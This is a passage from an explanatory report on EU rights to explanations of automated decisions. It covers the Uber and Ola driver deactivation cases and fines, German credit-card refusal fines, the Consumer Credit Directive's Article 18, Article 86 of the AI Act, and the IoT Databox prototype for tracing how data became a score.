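| Deactivation for suspected fraud (Uber) | Software checked drivers' conduct against dozens of rules, and Uber closed the account | Yes for three drivers, no for one | The decision and the logic behind it, to the three |
| Ride allocation (Uber and Ola) | Software matched waiting drivers with passengers | Yes | Factors and their weight |
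| Pricing (Uber) | Software set the price of a ride in advance | Yes | Factors and their weight |
| Ratings (Uber) | Software averaged passengers' ratings of a driver | Yes | Factors and their weight |
| Fraud-probability score (Ola) | Software estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud | Yes | Factors and their weight |
| Earnings profile (Ola) | Software profiled drivers by their earnings | Yes | Factors and their weight |
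| Deductions (Ola) | Software took money off a driver's pay for rides marked invalid | Yes, already in 2021 | The logic of the deduction |

The table is vague about the data because the companies had disclosed so little about them, which was much of the reason for suing.

Pricing was a difficult case because the software may change the pay for a single ride by only a few cents. The appeal court therefore considered the system as a whole. Uber applies it to every passenger, so drivers face "successive decisions, each with financial consequences" that determine their income. This approach is sensible for people who live off many small payments. It would help a home-insurance customer less, because she usually gets one price a year. But if her insurer recalculated the premium every week from her phone's location, she could make a similar argument.

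### When a human review counts

Uber's main defence on deactivation was that people had made the decisions. Its fraud software, ERAF, produced a first result, which two members of its operational risk team then examined. Uber's protocols required them to look at facts beyond those the software had found. Both also had to agree before closing an account, as the Dutch law firm De Clercq explains. The district court had accepted this as meaningful human intervention in 2021.

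According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber could not explain to the appeal court how the two employees had influenced its decisions about three of the four drivers. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, adds that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

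The court therefore treated the three deactivations as solely automated. The effects were significant because Uber had ended the drivers' contracts and they could no longer earn money through its app.

The remaining driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

An interview does not prove that a review was genuine, because an employee can listen to the driver and then approve whatever the software suggested. But the driver can at least confirm that the interview took place, whereas a written protocol only describes what employees are supposed to do. A company that wants to prove its reviews are genuine should keep the reviewers' notes on each case and count how often they reject the software's flags. If reviewers have confirmed the last thousand flags in a row, the company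 will have trouble convincing a court that they made their own decisions.

The regulators' 2018 guidelines required reviewers to have the authority to change a result. The Dutch data protection authority said in draft guidance from March 2025, described by PPC Land, that reviewers must also change the result when the case calls for it.

### Trade secrets and fraudsters

Uber argued that the information the drivers wanted contained trade secrets about its anti-fraud processes. It said that if it shared them, people could get around its checks and competitors could exploit what they learned. Ola also said that disclosure could harm its trade secrets.

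The court rejected these arguments on two grounds. According to BDK Advokati, it held that the GDPR's exception for other people's rights limits only the right to a copy of one's data, not the right to information about automated decisions. Metikoš (2023) describes the second ground in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"). Dutch law lets a company refuse access to protect others only where that is necessary and proportionate, and refusing everything was neither, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving part of the information. The second ground is more consistent with the later *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which leaves some room for trade secrets.

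Uber has good reason to keep its threshold for flagging fraud secret. If it announced that it flags anyone who takes more than five long detours a week, some drivers would take five. But a driver accused of fraud mainly needs to know about his own rides. Uber could write, "On 3 March you drove 14 kilometres for a trip that normally takes 9." That would let an honest driver reply that roadworks had forced him off the usual route, without telling a dishonest one much he didn't already know.

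Uber told the driver it interviewed, in a message, what behaviour had led to the deactivation, but its messages to the other three drivers gave no specific details.

The fraud argument is stronger for a score like Ola's. Someone who knew exactly how much each kind of behaviour raised the score could change whatever was easiest and keep cheating, but the court did not require that much detail.

### What the companies had to disclose

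The companies had to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level", a standard taken from the regulators' 2018 guidelines. The information also had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Metikoš concludes that the court effectively required an explanation of the decision itself.

The two requirements do not fit together well. Suppose Ola told a driver that cancelled rides account for 30% of its fraud score across all drivers. He would still not know whether his own cancellations had raised his score or whether Ola had counted them correctly. The CJEU's later standard would help him much more, because it requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

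The court also limited the right to an explanation to decisions that are solely automated, as Austria's highest administrative court later did. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can be crucial even if a human makes the final decision. Under this limit, a company that reviews its decisions properly does not have to explain what its software contributed to them. This encourages companies to review decisions properly, but a driver would not know if the reviewer had relied on a faulty score.

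In the case about matching and pricing, Uber had sent the drivers a general description of their data as a PDF. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that a PDF is not a machine-readable format and gave Uber a month from service of the order to comply or face a penalty. The format matters because a union that wants to compare thousands of rides needs files it can load into a spreadsheet.

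### The penalty payments

In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not adequately explained its automated decisions to two of the deactivated drivers. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reported that the court accepted Uber's explanation to a third.

By then Uber had had plenty of time to answer. It owed €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and the amount was still growing. The drivers' union ADCU, which was not a neutral observer, said in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge had questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests.

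This was far more enforcement than CK got against her credit agency in Vienna. But a full year at €4,000 a day would cost Uber only €1.46 million, or about 0.003% of its 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. If Uber believed that an explanation would expose its fraud checks, it had little financial reason to give one.

It is unclear what Ola handed over, or whether any driver had to enforce the order against it.

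### The €825 million fine

A much larger penalty came from a complaint by 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted it to the French data protection authority in 2020. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. In August 2026 it fined Uber another €824,990,000 for automated decisions.

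The last fine concerned conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems flagged drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings and temporarily deactivated them. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation could become permanent. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the decisions.

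Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes two of the triggers: taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Either can have an innocent cause, since a driver may turn off the main road to avoid an accident or cancel because the passenger never appeared.

Uber strongly disagrees with the decision. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it has never automated permanent deactivations, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also considers the fine disproportionate because few people were affected, with 126 drivers in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021.

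That figure covers one reason for deactivation in one year. It leaves out temporary suspensions, which were a large part of the case and cost drivers income even when they lasted only two days. Uber's claim about permanent deactivations is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 judgment, though the court ruled as it did because Uber had not shown what its reviewers did. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet.

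The fine does not provide the drivers with compensation or an explanation for their suspensions. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### What drivers learned by pooling their data

A driver can see from his own records that he is earning less, but he can't easily tell whether Uber changed how it sets pay or he had a bad month. If hundreds of drivers make access requests and combine the answers, an analyst can compare similar rides.

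Suppose an eight-kilometre evening ride used to pay between €13 and €14 and now pays between €9 and €16 (the figures are invented). A driver who gets €10 might blame bad luck. The pooled records would show that distance and time of day predict pay much less well than before, so the analyst could look for other factors that predict it.

WIE International, a Dutch foundation, is using pooled records in a class action against Uber. It wants to represent everyone who has driven for Uber since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, argues that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides through unlawful automated decisions. The foundation wants Uber to stop making such decisions, delete the data it used for these systems and pay damages.

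The foundation commissioned the economic consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses using records of completed rides, which it had obtained through access requests. Oxera preliminarily found that 48% of drivers in the Dutch data were earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% had lost income, with an average loss of £5,337 a year.

These are a claimant's estimates, and the court has not yet tested them. By the same figures, slightly more than half of the Dutch drivers had not lost income. Drivers who share their records may also be less happy with their pay than most drivers. Oxera's calculation is convincing only if it separates the effect of Uber's software from other causes, such as weaker demand or more drivers competing for the same rides.

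Even a perfect analysis of completed rides would miss the rides Uber offered to someone else, because a driver's records don't include them. That makes it much harder to reconstruct how Uber allocates work than how it pays for it. WIE International says drivers still do not know exactly which data Uber uses, what it concludes about them, or how their own behaviour affects their income. The 2023 orders gave only the drivers who had sued a right to an answer.

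### If access requests become easier to refuse

The Digital Omnibus, the pending package of amendments to the GDPR, could make such cases harder to bring. Turki reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, in a study for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the Commission's proposals to four earlier workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola.

They found that companies would have broader grounds to resist an access request made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Companies could have raised that objection against the drivers in these cases, who wanted to organise and bargain. Workers might have to make more specific requests, which is difficult when they don't know what the company holds. They might also need a lawyer just to challenge a refusal.

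The study also suggests that Uber would have had a stronger defence of its deactivations. The company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a human could have made the decisions. It would still have owed drivers an explanation.

The limits on access requests would probably do more damage. Pooling works only if many drivers get their records, and few would go to court over a refused request just so they could add to a dataset.

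### What a driver needed on the day

Uber told three of the four drivers in the deactivation case in a message that it had closed their accounts for fraud, but gave no details of the alleged fraud. It told them that the decision was final and that it could not reactivate the accounts.

To defend himself, a driver would have needed to know which rides looked suspicious and why, and whether anyone had checked them. He would also have needed his own trip records and a chance to reply to someone who could change the decision, preferably before he lost his income. Uber could have provided most of this straight away, because its software had just flagged the conduct.

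The drivers first had to win a ruling that Uber had not shown any meaningful human review. In October 2023, more than two and a half years after the first judgment in their case, two of them were still waiting for an adequate explanation. By then, a driver accused of an unnecessary detour would have struggled to remember the trip, let alone prove that there had been roadworks.

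## Unexplained credit refusals: two German fines and the 2026 consumer credit rules

Credit card applicants in Germany sought explanations by complaining to their data protection authorities. This was cheaper than the route Uber's drivers took, which required lawyers, a union and several years in court. Berlin's authority fined a bank in 2023 for not explaining an automated refusal, and Hamburg's fined a financial company in 2025 for a similar failure. Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has also provided a right to an explanation, which applies to many refusals that the GDPR may not cover.

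### Berlin: refused with a good score and a high income

A man applied to a Berlin bank for a credit card and gave his personal details, income and occupation. The bank's software combined his answers with information from outside sources and turned him down without a specific reason. He had a good SCHUFA credit score and a high, regular income, so he doubted the result and asked about it. The bank described its scoring in general terms but refused to tell him why it considered him a poor credit risk.

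The authority, BlnBDI, fined the bank €300,000. BlnBDI's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023*, cites Article 5(1)(a) of the GDPR, which requires transparent processing; Article 15(1)(h), on access requests; and Article 22(3), which lists the safeguards for automated decisions.

The authority reasoned that the man couldn't meaningfully contest the refusal without reasons specific to his case. It took this view more than a year before *Dun & Bradstreet*, when the regulators' 2018 guidelines still suggested that a general answer to an access request was enough. The bank could have relied on those guidelines in court, but it accepted the fine, so no judge examined the authority's reasoning.

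The bank had a high turnover and had deliberately designed its application and information process this way, and both counted against it. The fine was lower because the bank admitted the infringement, had already changed its processes and promised further improvements.

According to the authority, a bank must tell a rejected applicant the decisive reasons, including specific information about the data and factors behind the decision and the criteria for refusal as they applied to the applicant's case. In an invented example, an adequate letter might read: "We used the income and occupation you entered and an address record from a credit agency. The agency had no record of you at the address you gave, and our system rejects applications where the two do not match." The applicant could then send proof that he had recently moved. A general description of credit scoring would not have told him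 about the mismatch.

The fine made up more than half of the €549,410 that the authority imposed on private organisations that year, according to BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). The fine was far below the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Hamburg: several refusals and €492,000

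The Hamburg company rejected online credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When the customers asked why, the company's answers were too general for them to understand the refusals. The fine was €492,000, according to *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI).

The commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (HmbBfDI), describes two explanations the company had to give its customers. Under Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g), it had to explain clearly, when it collected the data, which criteria its system used. Under Article 15(1)(h), it also had to tell anyone who asked which factors had been decisive in their own case. Article 12(1) required both explanations to be intelligible. The commissioner considered the second explanation necessary for people to use their rights to human review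 and to contest the decision.

The report also explains that not having a credit card affects people significantly because they often can't rent a car or book a hotel without one. This is a fairly generous view of what counts as a significant effect, and a customer who can't get affordable home insurance could make a similar argument.

The report doesn't list any aggravating factors, but the company had failed several customers. Thomas Fuchs, the commissioner, said that companies that systematically give inadequate answers should expect a noticeable penalty, especially where people can't see how a decision was made. The company's cooperation and its considerable efforts to improve its processes reduced the fine substantially, and it too accepted the fine.

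During the proceedings, the company and the authority worked out wording for refusal letters that would make the reasons understandable while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. This is good evidence that lenders can do both. But the annual report doesn't reproduce the wording, so other lenders can't copy it.

In the same year, Hamburg fined a retailer €195,000 for repeatedly answering access, erasure and marketing requests late. An unhelpful answer can evidently bring a larger fine than a late one, although fines also depend on the company's size.

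In both credit card cases, the applicants had good reason to suspect that something was wrong. Someone with a mediocre credit record has the same right to an explanation but would probably blame the record for a refusal, and might never learn that the lender had entered the wrong income. Neither annual report mentions whether the applicants found out why the software had rejected them.

### A right that does not depend on full automation

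Both companies had let software decide alone. If an employee had properly considered each application, the companies could have argued that Article 22 did not apply and that they owed no explanation of the logic. For consumer credit, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), largely stops lenders from withholding an explanation on that ground.

The right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Even if a loan officer reads the whole file and makes the decision, the applicant can ask for an explanation if the officer used a computed score. The applicant doesn't have to show that the score was decisive or that the decision affected her significantly. She can ask even if she wasn't refused, for example if she received a smaller loan than she wanted.

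The directive generally covers consumer credit of up to €100,000, excluding mortgages. It also brings many "buy now, pay later" offers under the rules. In its statement *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), the Austrian retail association Handelsverband welcomes the protection against excessive debt but warns of high administrative costs and less freedom in how customers pay.

The directive would not have helped CK with her €10 phone contract, or the Austrian whom an energy supplier rejected. Under the directive, paying in instalments for a continuing service while receiving it is not credit. If a phone contract also lets the customer pay off a handset over two years, that part might well count as credit.

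#### What the lender must explain

The lender must explain the assessment clearly and comprehensibly, including the logic, risks and significance of the automated processing and its effects on the decision.

The last item is more precise than the GDPR's "envisaged consequences", which concern what may happen to the person. It requires the lender to say what the software contributed to the result. A loan officer might write (again with invented figures): "Our software put your monthly spending at €2,300, which left too little for the repayments. I checked your statements and agreed." The applicant would learn which figure to dispute and that a person had relied on it.

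The directive doesn't define the "risks", but they presumably include the software being wrong about this applicant, for example because it counted a one-off hospital bill as a regular expense or had very little data about her.

Article 18 also limits the reasons a lender may give. The assessment has to rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances. The lender may not use health data or other special categories of data, or treat social networks as an external source. Nor may it rely only on credit history, so a lender that said it had refused someone purely because of her repayment record would be admitting that its assessment was inadequate.

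The lender must give the explanation even if it bought the score from a credit bureau. Referring the applicant to SCHUFA would therefore not be enough, although the bureau may owe a separate explanation under the GDPR and, in Germany, section 37a. Lenders must also document their assessment procedures and keep the information they used, which should make decisions easier to reconstruct later.

#### Human review

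The directive treats the explanation as part of a right to "human intervention". The applicant should therefore be able to get it from a person, and a lender that offered only a chatbot would risk breaching the directive. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay it, so the reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy for an applicant who can't afford the repayments. But if the software recorded an applicant's salary as €1,200 instead of €2,100, the reviewer can correct the figure and approve the loan.

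A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant without delay. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also tell her that, and inform her of her right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. This information would have helped people who never found out that a score had affected them.

The article sets no deadline for the explanation, unlike the GDPR's rules on access requests. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the original loan officer. It doesn't mention trade secrets, which lenders will probably continue to cite.

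### Which countries have adopted the credit rules

Member states had to adopt the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). On 1 October 2026, seven weeks before the rules were due to apply, the European Commission gave 16 of the 27 member states, including Portugal, two months to transpose the directive, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported the same deadline for Spain. The Commission can take any state that misses the deadline to the CJEU.

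Austria is implementing the directive through its Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026. Germany's new consumer credit law, which contains section 37a, took effect on the day the directive's rules were due to apply.

The delays matter to borrowers because a directive generally creates no obligations for private companies until a country has written it into national law. An applicant in a country that hasn't done this can't sue a private bank for breaching Article 18. She can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but she would usually do better to make an access request under the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU.

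### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives people another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a company bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. As with Article 18, the right applies whether or not a human made the final decision.

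Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk systems. They include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud, and systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Home insurance is not on the list, so an insurer that fed the same phone data into two similar models could owe an explanation under Article 86 for a health premium but not for a home premium.

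The Act also applies only to AI systems, which broadly means software that infers how to produce its output. A machine-learning model would qualify, but a fixed table of points like SCHUFA's might not. Lenders can't avoid Article 18 by arguing that their system isn't AI, because any automated processing of personal data is enough to trigger it.

Article 86 of the AI Act requires the explanation to cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision". This would help someone who suspects that a reviewer simply followed a faulty score. But Article 86 doesn't expressly require the company to explain how the system processed that person's data, so it requires less detail about the data than the GDPR does after *Dun & Bradstreet*.

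The duty falls on the deployer, the company that uses the system, rather than the developer that built it. This is simple if a bank runs its own model. If a bureau runs the model and sells only the score, the bank could argue that it doesn't use the AI system, and the bureau could argue that it didn't decide on the loan. The CJEU closed a very similar gap in *SCHUFA*, but it was interpreting the GDPR.

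#### When Article 86 applies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The postponement covers the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets most of the duties for their developers and deployers. Article 86 is in a different part, so a person could argue that it has applied since August 2026.

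This argument is unlikely to help her much. Article 86 applies only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that classify it as high-risk don't apply yet. The duty to tell people that a company is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them has also been postponed, so she might not know there was anything to ask about. It would be safer to plan on these rules applying from December 2027.

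Even then, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 unless it significantly changes the model's design. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would count as a significant change.

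#### Where the rights overlap

Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so Article 18 will usually make it unnecessary for an ordinary consumer loan. Article 86 could matter more to a self-employed plumber seeking a business loan, because she is not acting as a consumer, or to someone whose life insurer used a model but left the decision to an underwriter.

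Arroyo Amayuelas (2025), in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits*, argues that the credit directive needs the GDPR and the AI Act to complement it. A rejected borrower still needs the GDPR to get a copy of her data, have mistakes corrected and question a credit bureau directly. The GDPR also lets authorities punish bad explanations, and they have already used it to fine two German companies. The AI Act's list of fines doesn't cover Article 86, so penalties for breaching it will depend on national law.

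A home-insurance customer has neither of the newer rights, since a quote is not credit and home insurance is missing from Annex III. She has to rely on the GDPR, and the insurer can still dispute whether her quote is an automated decision at all. A refused borrower may be able to use all three:

| Right | Trigger | Content | Who must explain | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Access request about a solely automated decision with significant effects; whether it reaches further is disputed | Logic actually applied to the person's data, significance and envisaged consequences | The controller that made the decision, including a credit bureau if the lender draws strongly on its score | 25 May 2018 |
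| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment that involves any automated processing of personal data | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The lender | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Harmful decision with significant effects, based on a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The company using the system | 2 December 2027 in practice; arguably 2 August 2026 |

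## The IoT Databox: showing how data became a score

A company can explain a result much more easily if its software has kept a record of how it was produced. In 2018, researchers at the University of Nottingham described a prototype, the IoT Databox, that creates such a record and shows it to the person affected. (IoT stands for "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects with an internet connection, such as smart plugs and door sensors.) The Databox is a small computer in her home that runs other companies' apps and lets her follow her data through an app to the result. One of the researchers' examples is an app that scores a home for an insurer.

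Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge also worked on the wider Databox project. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Towards trusted data sharing* lists the BBC, BT, Microsoft and Telefónica among the companies involved.

### Bringing the app to the data

A smart plug typically sends its readings to its manufacturer's servers, and other companies that want to use them get copies from there. With a Databox, a company's app does its calculations on a box in the customer's home instead, and only the result goes back to the company. A plug that reports every ten seconds produces about 260,000 readings a month, but an insurer might receive only a single number calculated from them.

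In the design that Urquhart and colleagues describe, the data take this route:

1. A driver, which is a small program with special privileges, collects data from a device or an online account.
2. The driver writes the data to a data store. Each source has its own store, and the box encrypts what is in it.
3. An app that the customer has downloaded runs in an isolated container, a sealed-off part of the box's software. The app can't contact her devices directly and has to go through the data stores.
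4. A component called the arbiter issues the app an access token, a digital pass that lets it use a store in the ways the customer has allowed.
5. The store answers the app's query and logs it.
6. If the app sends a result to a company, it does so through a separate store, which logs the export.

Lodge, Crabtree and Brown explain the tokens in more detail in *Developing GDPR Compliant Apps For The Edge*. When the customer installs an app, the arbiter records what the app may do. The app gets a token only when it requests one, usually just before it needs the data. Each token expires after a time, and the app must then request another.

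Keeping the data in separate stores limits the damage from a break-in, because an intruder would have to get into each store. The customer can see every access on a dashboard, preview a result before it leaves the box, and stop an app at any time.

However, Lodge, Crabtree and Brown (2018) point out in *IoT App Development* that the box doesn't prevent a device from bypassing it and sending data straight to another company. A company with several apps on the same box could also combine their results into a detailed profile without receiving any raw data. Urquhart and colleagues suggest that another app could check for this and warn the customer. That would help, but the app couldn't take into account what the company had already learned about her elsewhere.

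### The manifest, a consent form that the box enforces

Before installing an app, a customer has to complete its manifest. The manifest begins as a layered notice: a short description of what the app does, a fuller one with the information that Article 13 requires, and the complete legal terms. She can also use it to choose which data sources the app may read, how often it reads them and how often it reports.

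For a home-insurance app, the short description might be "We estimate how often your home is empty and send the insurer one score a month." Controls below it might let the customer switch off the door sensor or have the app read her power meter hourly instead of every ten seconds.

The box then turns her choices into rules that the arbiter enforces. If she has switched off the door sensor, the app can't get a token for the sensor's store. This protects her much better than an ordinary privacy policy, where she has to trust the company to respect her settings.

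The developer still limits her choice by marking each source as compulsory or optional. The frequency setting may also be less useful than it looks. *Privacy Engineering for Domestic IoT* (Lodge and Crabtree, 2019) explains that live energy data can reveal when people are at home, while daily readings cannot. An insurer that wanted to estimate occupancy would therefore have to make frequent readings compulsory, and a customer who objected could only refuse the app.

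The development software fills in much of the manifest automatically, because the app's design shows which data the app reads and where the results go. The developer still has to describe the app's purpose and benefits. Urquhart and colleagues concede that no technology can force a developer to do this in plain language.

Crabtree, Lodge and colleagues did not think that even a good manifest was enough. In *Building Accountability into the Internet of Things*, they argue that companies can no longer meet their duties to individuals merely by providing information "up front". In their example, the user of a health-insurance app knows that it draws on her activity, shopping, location and financial data, but she may still wonder, "just how has it arrived at the quotes that it does?" She might also want to know why her living-room radiators were on maximum at three in the morning, or why a large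 order of toilet roll has turned up on her doorstep.

No consent form could answer these questions, because each is about something that happened after she filled it in. The researchers call what was missing "runtime accountability", a system's ability to show, while running or afterwards, how it reached a particular result for a particular person.

### Building an app from nodes

Runtime accountability is hard to add to a finished app, so the researchers put it into the software that developers use to build one. Lodge, Brown and Crabtree (2018), in *Enabling Trusted App Development @ The Edge*, describe this development kit, which they adapted from an open-source IBM tool called Node-RED. A developer builds an app as a diagram by joining boxes, or nodes, with lines that show where the data go. There are three main types:

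- Source nodes supply data from a device or account.
- Process nodes do something with the data, such as calculating an average. The later papers treat "profilers", which infer something new about a person, as a type of their own.
- Output nodes act on the result. They might draw a chart, switch on a lamp or export a score.

A complete diagram is called a flow. In the home-insurance app, a source node supplies power readings to a process node that estimates occupancy. Another process node combines the estimate with data from the other sensors, and an output node sends the final score to the insurer.

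#### Tracking personal data

The kit labels the data on each line of the diagram as identifying, sensitive or otherwise personal. It also distinguishes what the app has inferred about the person from what it could infer. For example, under the researchers' rules, a phone's motion sensor can reveal its owner's gender if it records movement in all three directions at least 15 times a second. If the developer drops one direction, the label disappears. Bluetooth scans run at least every five minutes can reveal someone's relationships.

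These labels are mainly for developers, who may not realise how much seemingly harmless data can reveal. They could also improve an explanation, because each inference can carry a confidence value between 0 and 1. A customer who sees "occupied" next to her power readings should be able to tell that this is an estimate and how reliable it is.

#### Risk ratings

Each node also has a risk rating, which Urquhart and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating depends mostly on whether the node exports data, operates physical equipment, uses insecure hardware or runs unverified code. The kit combines the ratings into one for the whole app and updates it as the developer makes changes. Customers can see the app's rating in the app store, where apps that keep all data on the box also get a tick.

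The researchers call the rating a "placeholder". It would be of limited use to an insurance customer, who could learn little from it about whether the app's conclusions are right. An app that exports one number a month might look fairly safe even if that number is badly wrong and costs her a lot of money.

In 2019, Lodge and Crabtree added a form that helps developers decide whether they need a data protection impact assessment. They tried it on a health-insurance app that used heart data, a postcode and grocery purchases. Because the app contained a profiler, the question about evaluation and scoring was automatically marked "yes", and the developer could not change the answer without removing the profiler. The developer publishes the completed form with the app. The form doesn't assess the quality of the profiler, which the researchers considered outside the scope of their work.

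#### Recording each step

Every app built with the kit records the series of nodes that its data passed through and what the data looked like at each one. Developers don't have to write any code for this.

They can also build apps without the kit. The app store can give an unverified app a high risk rating, but a company that didn't want customers to inspect its calculations might accept the rating.

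### Following a result back to its source

The kit adds to each app an inspection interface that uses these records. In the version Crabtree and colleagues show, the customer sees the app's outputs at the top of the screen. Their example app processes a Twitter feed and has three outputs: a display, an exported result and a light bulb.

She clicks on the output she wants to understand, and the interface shows the path the data took to reach it. If she selects a node on that path, she sees the data entering and leaving it in real time. She can also scroll back through the history to when something surprising happened, such as the radiators coming on at three in the morning.

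Starting from the output is sensible because a customer usually begins with a result that puzzles her, and she may not know which of a dozen sensors to check first. The interface in one of the later papers puts the data sources at the top, which is better for someone who wants to know where her shopping data goes.

#### A home-insurance score

In the preprint of their paper, Urquhart and colleagues illustrate the interface with an app that calculates a score for a home-insurance quote. The customer first sees a list of timestamped power readings in watts. The first process node turns these readings into probabilities that the home is occupied or vacant at different times of day. The last node combines the probabilities with location, alarm and door-sensor data to produce the score.

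The researchers do not give a formula, so all the numbers below are invented, and location is left out to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose that the customer opens the interface, clicks on the exported score and works her way back to the node that estimates occupancy:

| Time of day | Average power | Probability occupied | Probability vacant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 95 W | 0.40 | 0.60 |
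| 6 am to noon | 60 W | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Noon to 6 pm | 55 W | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 6 pm to midnight | 110 W | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The average probability that her home is occupied is 0.25, which the app calls *o*. It also uses her alarm use, *a*, and her unlocked-door rate, *d*. She sets the alarm on 60% of the occasions when she goes out, so *a* is 0.60, and leaves a door unlocked on 10% of them, so *d* is 0.10. The last node calculates the score, where a higher number means a greater risk:

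score = 100 × [0.5(1 − *o*) + 0.3(1 − *a*) + 0.2*d*]

| Input | Value | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, *o* | 0.25 | 100 × 0.5 × 0.75 | 37.5 |
| Alarm use, *a* | 0.60 | 100 × 0.3 × 0.40 | 12 |
| Unlocked-door rate, *d* | 0.10 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.10 | 2 |
| Score | | | 51.5 |

She can see that the app's estimate of how often her home is empty accounts for nearly three-quarters of her score, while the unlocked door hardly affects it.

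She can also find a mistake that she would probably miss if she had only a copy of her data. Suppose she sleeps at home every night, but because she uses very little electricity while asleep, the app concludes that her home is probably empty between midnight and six. The power readings are correct, so she would find nothing wrong with them on their own. If the insurer told her only that her occupancy was 0.25, she could suspect an error but wouldn't know whether it came from the meter or the app, whereas the interface shows her the step where it arose.

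This example assumes the developer has chosen to display the formula. The interface in the papers shows a node's inputs and output, but apparently not the calculation inside it. Without the formula, the customer would see the inputs 0.25, 0.60 and 0.10 and the output 51.5, and would have to guess which input mattered most.

Lodge and colleagues wanted to attach plain-English descriptions of how nodes work, which would be enough for a simple weighted sum. They expected explanations to become more important as apps adopted machine learning, but machine learning would also make explanations harder to provide.

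### Where the display stops

The score of 51.5 then leaves the box. The insurer charges €240 a year for scores below 45 and €300 for scores of 45 or more (these prices are also invented), so it quotes the customer €300.

The interface shows her that the app sent 51.5 to the insurer, but it can't show the price rule, which is on the insurer's computers. So she can't tell that her score put her in the more expensive band, or that there are only two bands. Someone with a score of 44 would pay €60 less than she does, while someone with a score of 90 would pay the same. She may also wonder whether the price depends on anything besides the score, such as her past claims.

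She has a complete explanation of a number that means very little to her, but almost no explanation of the price she has to pay. She would have to ask the insurer about the rule that sets it.

Lodge and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot monitor their data once an app has exported it, although the box records every export. That record could still help in a dispute. If the insurer said her score was 61.5, she could show that the app had sent 51.5.

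#### Calculating the price at home

An insurer could avoid the gap by letting the app calculate the price as well. In the published version of their paper, Urquhart and colleagues replace the home-insurance example with a health-insurance app that does this. The app estimates the customer's activity level from a fitness tracker and sensors in her home, and a calorie band from her shopping. It uses these to predict her life expectancy and risk of critical illness, then produces a quote. All of this happens on the box, so she can inspect every step up to the price.

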